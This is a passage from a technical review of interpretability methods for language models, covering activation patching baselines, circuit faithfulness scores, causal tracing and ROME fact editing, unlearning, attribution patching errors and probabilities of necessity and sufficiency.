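Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism, and the Name Movers' attention supports this. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After the replacement, they attended in the same way to the new correct name. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the four S-Inhibition Heads in the noisy run recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a replacement, because these heads were no longer enough to direct the Name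 Movers.

The amount of noise matters too. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still give the correct answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original experiments. A researcher who uses noise should therefore check first that the noise has removed the behaviour.

### One circuit, many scores

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the test but kept the circuit the same.

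| Change to the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Replace single connections between components instead of whole heads | Rises, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Falls |
| Replace activations at every token position, not only at specified ones | Falls |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement values | Rises |
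| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Rises |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Rises |

A score above 100% means the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

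The last change in the table, between dividing the averages and averaging each prompt's percentage, can greatly affect the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average of 1.5 by the model's average of 2.25 gives 67%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Scores for individual prompts in GPT-2 small reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

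Miller and colleagues use a model compiled by Tracr to argue that more than one of these tests can be correct. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head takes only position information from the input. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling that connection changes nothing and the circuit can leave it out. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so under that test the circuit must include the connection.

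An earlier benchmark tested three search methods that resample activations, but it took the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and the methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues made all three methods score connections and compared the results with the circuit required under resampling. Every method recovered that circuit perfectly. Whether finding the position is part of the task depends on what the researcher wants to explain and cannot be determined from the weights.

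Faithfulness scores often contain the baseline a second time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses mean ablation, defines the score as

(circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated),

where each term is an average output. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3. If ablating everything gives 0, the score is 75%. If it gives −4, as it would with a corrupted prompt that reverses the answer, the score is 7/8, or 88%. If it gives 2, the score is 50%.

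Later studies disagree about how much the replacement value matters. Li and Subramani removed circuits from five models of up to 4 billion parameters, replacing them once with zeros and once with means, and recorded the loss of accuracy on six tasks. The two sets of losses correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits of single neurons, depending on the method used to find the circuit. The losses may have agreed closely because many of these circuits consisted largely of MLP layers that every task needs, and removing those may ruin the answer whatever replaces them. Li and Subramani's test also differs from that of Miller and colleagues, who kept the circuit and removed the rest.

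Rankings of single heads seem more sensitive to the baseline. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one, and checked how well the ranking picked out the circuit's backup heads. The AUROC was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled activations, 0.699 with random values of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also reports that faithfulness varied more with zeros than with means. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, zeroing every head except those with importance scores near zero preserved accuracy well on several languages. Yet removing those low-scoring heads did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the others had removed interference.

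### What a corrupted prompt can reveal

If a component has the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts, patching it changes nothing, so a pair of prompts can reveal only the components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it represents the landmark. Replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows what determines which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

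They also list corruptions for the task with Mary and John. Adapted to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", the main ones are:

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name | Its position, and the fact that a name repeats |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name and its position | The fact that a name repeats |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether a name repeats | The first two names |
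| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and whether one repeats | The form of the sentence |

In the first row of the table, a name repeats at the same positions in both prompts, so the heads that detect the repetition (the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads) contribute almost nothing to the difference, however much the behaviour relies on them. The last row removes the repetition, so their effects can be measured.

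This explains why the Induction Heads dropped out of the top 26 by total indirect effect when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used prompts with the two names swapped. With prompts that use three unrelated names instead, all nine heads that detect repetition are in the top 26.

| Group | Heads | Rank when corrupted in a clean run | Rank when restored in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.9, 5.8 | 2, 8, 9, 22 | 19, 52, 32, 59 |
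| Duplicate Token | 3.0, 0.1, 0.10 | 5, 14, 16 | 63, 139, 129 |
| Previous Token | 4.11, 2.2 | 7, 26 | 62, 123 |

The right-hand column shows that even a suitable prompt is not enough if the researcher restores only heads, because these heads depend on the rest of the circuit.

Zhang and Nanda did detect one of two Induction Heads with a prompt that still repeated a name. They replaced only the second "John", as in the second row of the table of prompts. This also changes where the repeated name first occurs, which may be why they detected the head. They missed most of the Name Movers in the same experiment. When they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, or added noise to them, nearly every method they tried found all three Name Movers.

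A single pair of prompts is a poor basis for claiming that a component plays no part in a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with small changes to the prompt, to learn what each component responds to, and then confirming a complete circuit with prompts that vary everything it should respond to.

### The choice of output measure

The output also needs a reference, such as the wrong name in the logit difference. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, and the researcher scores "Mary" against the random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over one that does not appear in the clean prompt.

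The measure has to suit the replacement value. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want their circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. But the logit difference between two names would still miss most of that mechanism, because equal increases in both logits cancel out.

The change in probability from the same contribution also depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit of "Mary" can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 27% to 73%, while the logit difference rises by 2 in both cases. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can therefore hide a head that works against the right answer. After they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the model gave the original right name a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a Negative Name Mover could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and went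 undetected because their threshold was a fall of about 0.027. When they used three unrelated names instead, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they detected neither Negative Name Mover using probability. They detected both heads in both experiments using the logit difference.

The choice of measure also affected their results on facts. When they replaced the subject, the total effect at its last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when measured by logit difference.

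The logit difference can also make damage to the model look like recovery. Suppose the difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on a corrupted prompt that swaps the right and wrong answers. A patch that damages the model so that it favours neither answer brings the difference to 0, which looks like 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking whether the right answer's score rose or the wrong answer's fell.

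Accuracy misses partial contributions. If three components each add 1 to a logit difference of 3, removing any one of them leaves the answer correct, so each appears to have no effect. The KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all words before and after the intervention, detects both helpful and harmful components, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. All these measures can be computed from the same run, so using several takes almost no extra compute. When the results differ, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

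### Is any baseline privileged?

Minimally different prompts let a researcher ask a precise question while holding most other things constant. Grammar, topic and sentence length are the same in both runs, so the researcher can study how the model picks a name without first understanding how it parses the sentence. Each patched activation is also one that the network produces on an ordinary prompt. For such reasons, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables in language models, supplies a fixed set of corrupted prompts for every example.

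Li and Janson object that building these prompts takes ingenuity and judgement, and that some behaviours have no obvious corrupted prompt. For example, it is hard to say what small change to a prompt would isolate the ability to write a clear paragraph. A corrupted prompt that closely resembles the clean one may also give the component an activation that still helps with the task, which makes the component look less important than it is.

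Averages avoid both problems, because a researcher can compute them for any text and they do not depend on the particular prompt. They can also reveal components that a comparison between two prompts would miss, since a component that does the same thing on both prompts drops out of the comparison even if the behaviour depends on it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than activation patching.

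But replacing a component with its average is a lenient test of whether the component is irrelevant. If the component plays no part, replacing it with any value it takes on ordinary text should work equally well. In the same paper, this stricter test was much harder to pass than mean ablation. The average also depends on the dataset, and the example with m² shows that using it can produce an effect even when the component's information makes no difference.

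The better baseline depends on the question. A corrupted prompt is suited to studying why the model answered "Mary" rather than "John", while an average over varied text is suited to studying what the model needs to produce a name there at all. If a component matters against several baselines, the finding is less likely to be a product of one of them. An effect that appears against only one baseline may still be real, as with the heads that detect repetition, but researchers must state which baseline they used.

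The choice of replacement also affects benchmark results. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues used one fast approximate method to find circuits in GPT-2 small with three types of replacement, then scored every circuit with corrupted prompts. On a scale where 0 means that the circuit behaves exactly like the model, circuits found with corrupted prompts scored 0.03, those found with means 0.29 and those found with optimal constants 0.30. They had expected corrupted prompts to do best, because that search used the same kind of replacement as the scoring. They also ran the searches on a model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly which connections each search found. Means did best on this test, with an AUROC of 0.78, followed by optimal constants with 0.77 and corrupted prompts with 0.73.

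## Localisation: what it means to find where a behaviour happens

When a component has a large effect, researchers often say that a behaviour or a piece of knowledge is located there. "Located" can mean at least four things, and each can be true of a different place in the same network.

Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" as follows. At the word "Needle", the MLP in layer 5 responds to the name by adding a vector that represents "Seattle" to the residual stream. The stream carries this vector up to layer 20, where an attention head copies it to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. An experimenter corrupts the name, so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", and then restores the original stream at "Needle" just after layer 12. The model answers "Seattle" again, although layer 12 contributes nothing to that answer.

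| Claim about a site | Where it is true in the example | What a large indirect effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| The information passes through it | The stream at "Needle", from layer 5 to layer 20 | That the claim holds, for the prompts and baseline tested |
| It does the computation | The MLP in layer 5 (finding the city) and the head in layer 20 (copying it) | That the site's output matters, though the output may only repeat what its input contained |
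| Its weights store the fact | The MLP in layer 5 | Nothing directly |
| An edit works best there | Unknown until someone tries | Nothing directly |

An indirect effect can't show whether a layer stores a fact, because patching leaves the weights unchanged. If layer 5 stores the city, its weights still store it in the corrupted run, which fails only because the layer no longer receives the name. Editing differs from patching one activation in one run because it changes the weights for every later run.

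### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where language models store facts. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the input with random noise and then restores clean activations. In the clean run, the model assigns "Seattle" a probability P after the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the corrupted run, noise added to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", lowers this probability to P\*. A third run keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one token and one layer, and the probability of "Seattle" is then P_r.

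The total effect is P − P\*, and the pure indirect effect is P_r − P\*. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects, which Meng and colleagues averaged over 1,000 facts.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single token and layer had large effects in two regions. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the effect reached 8.7 points at layer 15, almost half of the total.

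They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, while the attention effect reached only 1.6. Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that restoring a single layer's output does almost nothing, because one layer adds little to the residual stream. Experimenters therefore restore a window of neighbouring layers, often five or ten, and report the effect under the window's middle layer. With a window of ten, an MLP "peak at layer 15" is the combined effect of about ten layers, and such curves are smooth partly because the windows overlap.

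In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject's last token but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made no such difference. MLPs in the middle layers therefore have to process the clean name before the rest of the network can use it. The experiment does not show what these MLPs compute. They might look up the city, or they might combine "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of the landmark from which later layers look up the city.

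The early site also appears in models other than GPT-2 XL. Park and Jo found it in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. All of these traces used noise, which can make the peak look sharper than replacing the subject does.

### From a trace to a theory of storage

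Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and outputs facts about it. In their account, these outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact equally well.

To test the idea on weights, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value v for a key k, so that Wk = v. The key k\* is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token, averaged over several contexts. The new value v\* is found by gradient descent as the MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, say "Paris". ROME then sets

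Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C is a matrix computed from the keys of ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other keys small. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, as intended.

ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer for 99.8% of the facts in one benchmark. But ROME's editing equation works for any matrix W, including one that never held the old fact. A successful edit therefore shows that an MLP at that layer can be made to supply a fact, as the conjecture about middle layers predicts, but not that this layer supplied the fact before.

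### Editing 652 facts

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should help researchers decide which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model completed correctly and used ROME to insert a false answer for each. For example, they used Sweden in place of Spain as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They edited each fact at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and separately at eight other layers from 1 to 28.

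Edit success was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

The tracing effect was the share of the true answer's lost probability that came back when a window of five MLP layers was restored at the token that gave the largest recovery.

At layer 6, the correlation between the two was −0.13. Edits there worked slightly worse for facts with larger tracing effects at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. They also used linear regression to see what predicts edit success:

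| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds a tenth of a percentage point.

The layer variable's 94.7% probably reflects mainly ROME's failure at layer 28, the last layer tested. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested. Where nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little variation for tracing to predict. But this ceiling can't fully explain why tracing predicts so little. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures of success and with ordinary fine-tuning, and tried erasing or strengthening the true fact instead of replacing it. Across editing methods and goals, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

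The clearest positive relation, still only about 3%, came from fine-tuning the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject. That task has the same input and goal as causal tracing, so of all the edits, it should follow the tracing results most closely.

### Must an edit go where the fact is?

The case against tracing as a guide to storage can be set out in steps:

1. The layer where restoring best recovers a fact is the layer that stores it.
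2. An edit replaces a fact best at the layer that stores it.
3. Edits should therefore work best where the fact's tracing effect is largest.
4. They do not.

At least one of the two assumptions at the start must be false. Hase and colleagues reject the assumption that an edit works best at the storage site, and suggest that an edit elsewhere can override the stored fact. In the Space Needle example, suppose the MLP in layer 5 contributes 3 to the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris", and nothing else affects the difference. An edit to layer 12 that subtracts 8 brings the difference to −5. The model now answers "Paris", although layer 5 still contributes 3 towards "Seattle".

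They hypothesise that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, which is close to the original conjecture about middle layers. They find this puzzling, though, and cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues had cited evidence that reordering layers does little harm.

A newer explanation is that no single layer retrieves a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They passed the representation of the name through only a few layers and gave the skipped layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. In their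 illustration, the search jumps from the token vectors to layer 4, then to layer 8.

Most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent, and a second, deeper set usually worked too. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step the representation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. This fits the results of Hase and colleagues, though the alternative routes make it less clear why changing one step should be enough.

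The peak of a trace moves when a prompt is reworded, even though the weights stay the same, which is another reason to doubt that the peak marks where a fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The peak for "Seattle" moved from layer 18 to layer 14 when the wording about the Space Needle changed. These are only a few examples. The model might store a fact in several layers and use different ones for different wordings, but then a single trace would miss some of them.

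Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing experiments measure different things. Tracing shows which representations carry the information during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights has the desired result. Both assumptions in the argument are therefore doubtful, and its conclusion is only that a trace can be correct about the flow of information without helping to choose which layer to edit.

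### What a successful edit is evidence of

Many papers propose a location for a behaviour, edit it, and take the change in behaviour as confirmation. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a case where this evidence looked strong. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, and had made the model's answers more truthful by steering those heads. Wang and Veitch found that steering 16 random heads in the same way was far less effective.

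But the comparison was unfair to the random heads, because the steering directions came from the same activations as the probes. A head on which the probe did badly probably also got a poor direction. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edits to the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads' output weights, but edits to random sets often did just as well. They then trained edits on 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these edits matched the fine-tuning, and none of the five heads had a high probe score.

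A trained edit shows what the rest of the network can be made to do by changing a given point. Every attention head writes to the residual stream, so edits at many points may work equally well. Truthfulness is a broad disposition and may be easier than a single fact to change from any point, but the ROME results at nearly every layer of GPT-J suggest that single facts can also be changed from many points. An edit supports a claim about location only if comparable edits elsewhere fail, and few papers check this.

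Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, question whether such edits change knowledge. If an edit makes a model name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also complete a sentence about Rome with "Canada", and a new fact about toothache should extend to "tooth pain". ROME's edits failed both kinds of test. The same localisation methods also worked for grammar, picking out one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold patterns of word use, not knowledge.

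That conclusion may set too strict a standard for storing a fact. A model could store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" in a form that lets it recall the capital from the country but not the country from the capital, and its weights would still contain information about Canada. The failed tests are better evidence that the edits were incomplete than that the fact isn't stored, because an edit that reached everything the model uses to represent the fact should have changed its answers to more than one phrasing.

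### When the right location helps

Removing a fact from a model takes more than overriding it. In the Space Needle example, an edit at layer 12 leaves "Seattle" in the output of layer 5, and a differently worded prompt or a little more training might bring it back. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, is therefore a harder test of localisation.

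In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing which weights to train. In the first, they ranked components by their effect on the output, using causal tracing or a fast approximation to it. In the second, they looked for the MLP layers that add the fact to the subject's representation. For athletes and their sports, these were the layers over which the accuracy of probes for the sport rose rapidly. For other facts, they first found the components that write the answer to the output, and then the MLPs that act through those components.

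On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, choosing which weights to update by their effect on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model. Training only the fact-lookup MLPs gave edits that held up better when the question became multiple choice. The edits also resisted relearning, in which Guo and colleagues retrained the model on half of the forgotten facts and tested whether the other half returned. The researchers expected this because a ranking by output effects favours components that extract and format many kinds of answers, and changing those components can hide a fact without removing it. Localisation helped here, but the researchers needed a hypothesis about what each stage does as well as a ranking of effects.

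Nobody knows the true location of an ordinary fact, and using one attribution method to grade another is circular. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient method removed the details much more thoroughly when given the correct weights.

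This shows that knowing where a fact is stored is valuable, but not that ordinary training stores facts in such definite locations. The experiment forced each group of facts into its own set of weights, whereas in ordinary training, training on any fact can update all the weights.

The benefit may also depend on the kind of behaviour. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compared unlearning biological knowledge, which relied mainly on MLPs, with unlearning induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, which relied mainly on attention. It concludes that choosing weights by localisation works better for knowledge, because MLP circuits shift less during further training. For claims about storage, *Where Identity Lives* (2026) recommends supplementing causal tracing with tests on the weights themselves, such as transplanting them.

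### What averages hide

Some studies do find that traces predict good places to edit. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), the layers and word positions with higher average indirect effects also gave better edits. This need not conflict with the results on GPT-J, because a relation between averages can disappear for individual facts. Consider two invented facts:

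| | Layer 6 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Edit success, both facts | 0.99 | 0.97 |

On average, the layer with the higher tracing effect is also the better one to edit. For fact B, however, the trace peaks at layer 16 but the edit works better at layer 6. Hase and colleagues found many facts like B. ROME and its successor usually edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but many traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Researchers can therefore use an average trace to find a good layer to edit, even if it doesn't locate any particular fact.

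Averaging can also hide a component's effect. A head that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of 0. Averaging the absolute values gives 2 instead, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) do this for the fast estimates in *AtP* so that opposite effects don't cancel. But random variation around zero no longer cancels either, so a head with no consistent role gets a positive score.

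Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much effects vary across prompts in GPT-2 small. They used exact patching on single connections between components, one prompt at a time, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. The average is still reliable despite this large variation, because with 100 independent prompts its standard error is 0.5/√100, or 5% of the mean. Two connections whose averages are 20% apart would rarely swap ranks.

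The instability becomes serious when researchers use rough estimates and then keep only the connections that score above a cut-off. Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561. Two equal-sized circuits with that score share about 72% of their connections. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.799.

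Changing the search settings could alter the circuit more than changing the data. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, two searches on the later-year task returned circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The circuits matched the full model about equally well, each disagreeing with it on about a fifth of the prompts. If two nearly separate sets of connections reproduce the behaviour equally well, neither search has found a unique location for it. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

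For single effects, the remedy is a confidence interval. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the effect as an average over a stated population of prompts and a stated set of interventions. If each score lies between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the average over n randomly drawn tests is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this requires 738 tests. The guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. Asiaee gives a wider interval that remains valid however often they look: after 1,000 tests, the simplest version has a margin of 0.095 instead of 0.043. Neither interval covers errors from the choice of baseline, because a different corrupted prompt defines a different quantity.

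### Estimating many effects from one gradient

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients.

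Let a be a component's activation in the clean run, δ the difference between its corrupted and clean activations, and M the output score as a function of this activation. Corrupting the component has the effect

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a),

and attribution patching replaces it with a straight-line estimate,

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

The gradient ∇M(a) is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. For the toy network y = m + b + 2mb, the estimate for m is exact, because y is a straight line in m when b stays fixed. The slope is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, so the two gradients reproduce the total and the pure indirect effect respectively, and a better approximation would not remove the difference between them.

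The approximation is often inaccurate for attention. When only one token's score z varies, the weight that a head gives to that token follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose z is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of about −0.5. But the curve is nearly flat at z = 6, with a slope of 0.0025. Multiplying that slope by the change in z, −6, gives an estimate of −0.015, which is over thirty times too small. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

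They also describe errors that arise from cancellation. If a component's direct effect is 1.0 and its effect through later layers is −0.9, its true total effect is 0.1. An estimate that overstates the indirect part by 10% gives 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, so a component with a real effect drops far down the ranking. To avoid this, they compute the estimate repeatedly, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, so that the two parts do not always cancel.

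Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the later network responds to the change. To a second approximation, the error is

Δ − Δ̂ ≈ ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian of M. Unlike in the formula for the interaction, the component's own change appears on both sides, because the error depends on how the output curves along that change alone. The correction costs about three times as much as a single backward pass. When δ is large, splitting the change into smaller steps and correcting each one works better.

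Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small is a Previous Token Head in the circuit for the task with Mary and John. It ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
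|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The errors are largest for facts, even after correction, which makes gradients less reliable for finding where a model stores its knowledge. One possible reason is that the factual prompts were corrupted with a random token, a more drastic change than swapping two names.

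Averaging over more prompts will not necessarily make attribution patching more accurate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar from prompt to prompt, so averaging does not remove it. The paper therefore patches a small, well-chosen set of components exactly and uses the results to learn how to adjust the estimates for the rest.

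Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank components by estimated effect. Starting from the top, they patch each component exactly and discard those whose effects turn out to be small. This removes false positives but can't recover a component that attribution patching ranked too low, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components. This lets them put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

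## Causal necessity and sufficiency

An indirect effect is a matter of degree, but researchers often want a yes-or-no answer about whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behavior. An attention head is necessary for the output "Mary" if the model would not have produced it without that head, and sufficient if the head's output is enough to make the model produce it. Either claim can concern one prompt, an average over prompts, or every state the rest of the network could be in.

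### From one prompt to every background

Let Y be 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For the task with Mary and John, Y is 1 when the model scores "Mary" above "John". As before, x is the clean prompt, x* the corrupted one, and M(x) the output of component M on the clean prompt. For one pair of prompts,

M is necessary if Y(x) = 1 and Y(x, M(x*)) = 0,

M is sufficient if Y(x*) = 0 and Y(x*, M(x)) = 1.

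| Scope | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of prompts | The behaviour occurs in the clean run and disappears when M takes its corrupted value | The behaviour is absent from the corrupted run and appears when M takes its clean value |
| Average | The share of clean runs with the behaviour in which corrupting M removes it | The share of corrupted runs without the behaviour in which restoring M produces it |
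| Every background | The behaviour never occurs while M has its corrupted value, whatever the rest of the network does | The behaviour always occurs while M has its clean value, whatever the rest of the network does |

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses the tests in the first two rows. It replaces or restores the parts of an activation that relate to a concept, such as a country, and marks each example as passing or failing each test. It then reports a necessity rate, a sufficiency rate and the rate at which examples pass both tests. The joint rate has to be counted separately because, if 50% of examples pass each test, anywhere from 0 to 50% could pass both.

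The claim that fire needs oxygen covers all background conditions. Likewise, the claim that a behaviour needs a particular component covers every state of the rest of the network. A single patched run can refute this claim, but confirming it would take a run for every such state or a proof from the network's equations.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, defines both ideas for cases where nobody knows all the relevant conditions. Let X be 1 if the cause is present, and let Y₁ and Y₀ be the outcomes that would follow if X were 1 or 0. The probability of necessity is

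PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1),

the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. The probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0),

the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0), is the chance that the outcome follows the cause both ways.

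PN and PS can be very different. In data that Pearl adapts from southern Utah, 30 of 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout from nuclear tests died of leukaemia, as did 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. Pearl assumes the two groups were otherwise comparable and that radiation never prevented a death. PN, the chance that an exposed child who died would have lived without the exposure, is then about 37.5%. PS, the chance that a surviving child with low exposure would have died with high exposure, is about 0.016%. A court deciding whether to compensate a family needs PN, while an official deciding whether to allow more tests needs PS.

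For a network, let X = 1 mean that M has its clean value. If a researcher uses equal numbers of clean and corrupted runs, PN and PS are the two averages in the table above. Pearl also proves that

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) · PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) · PS.

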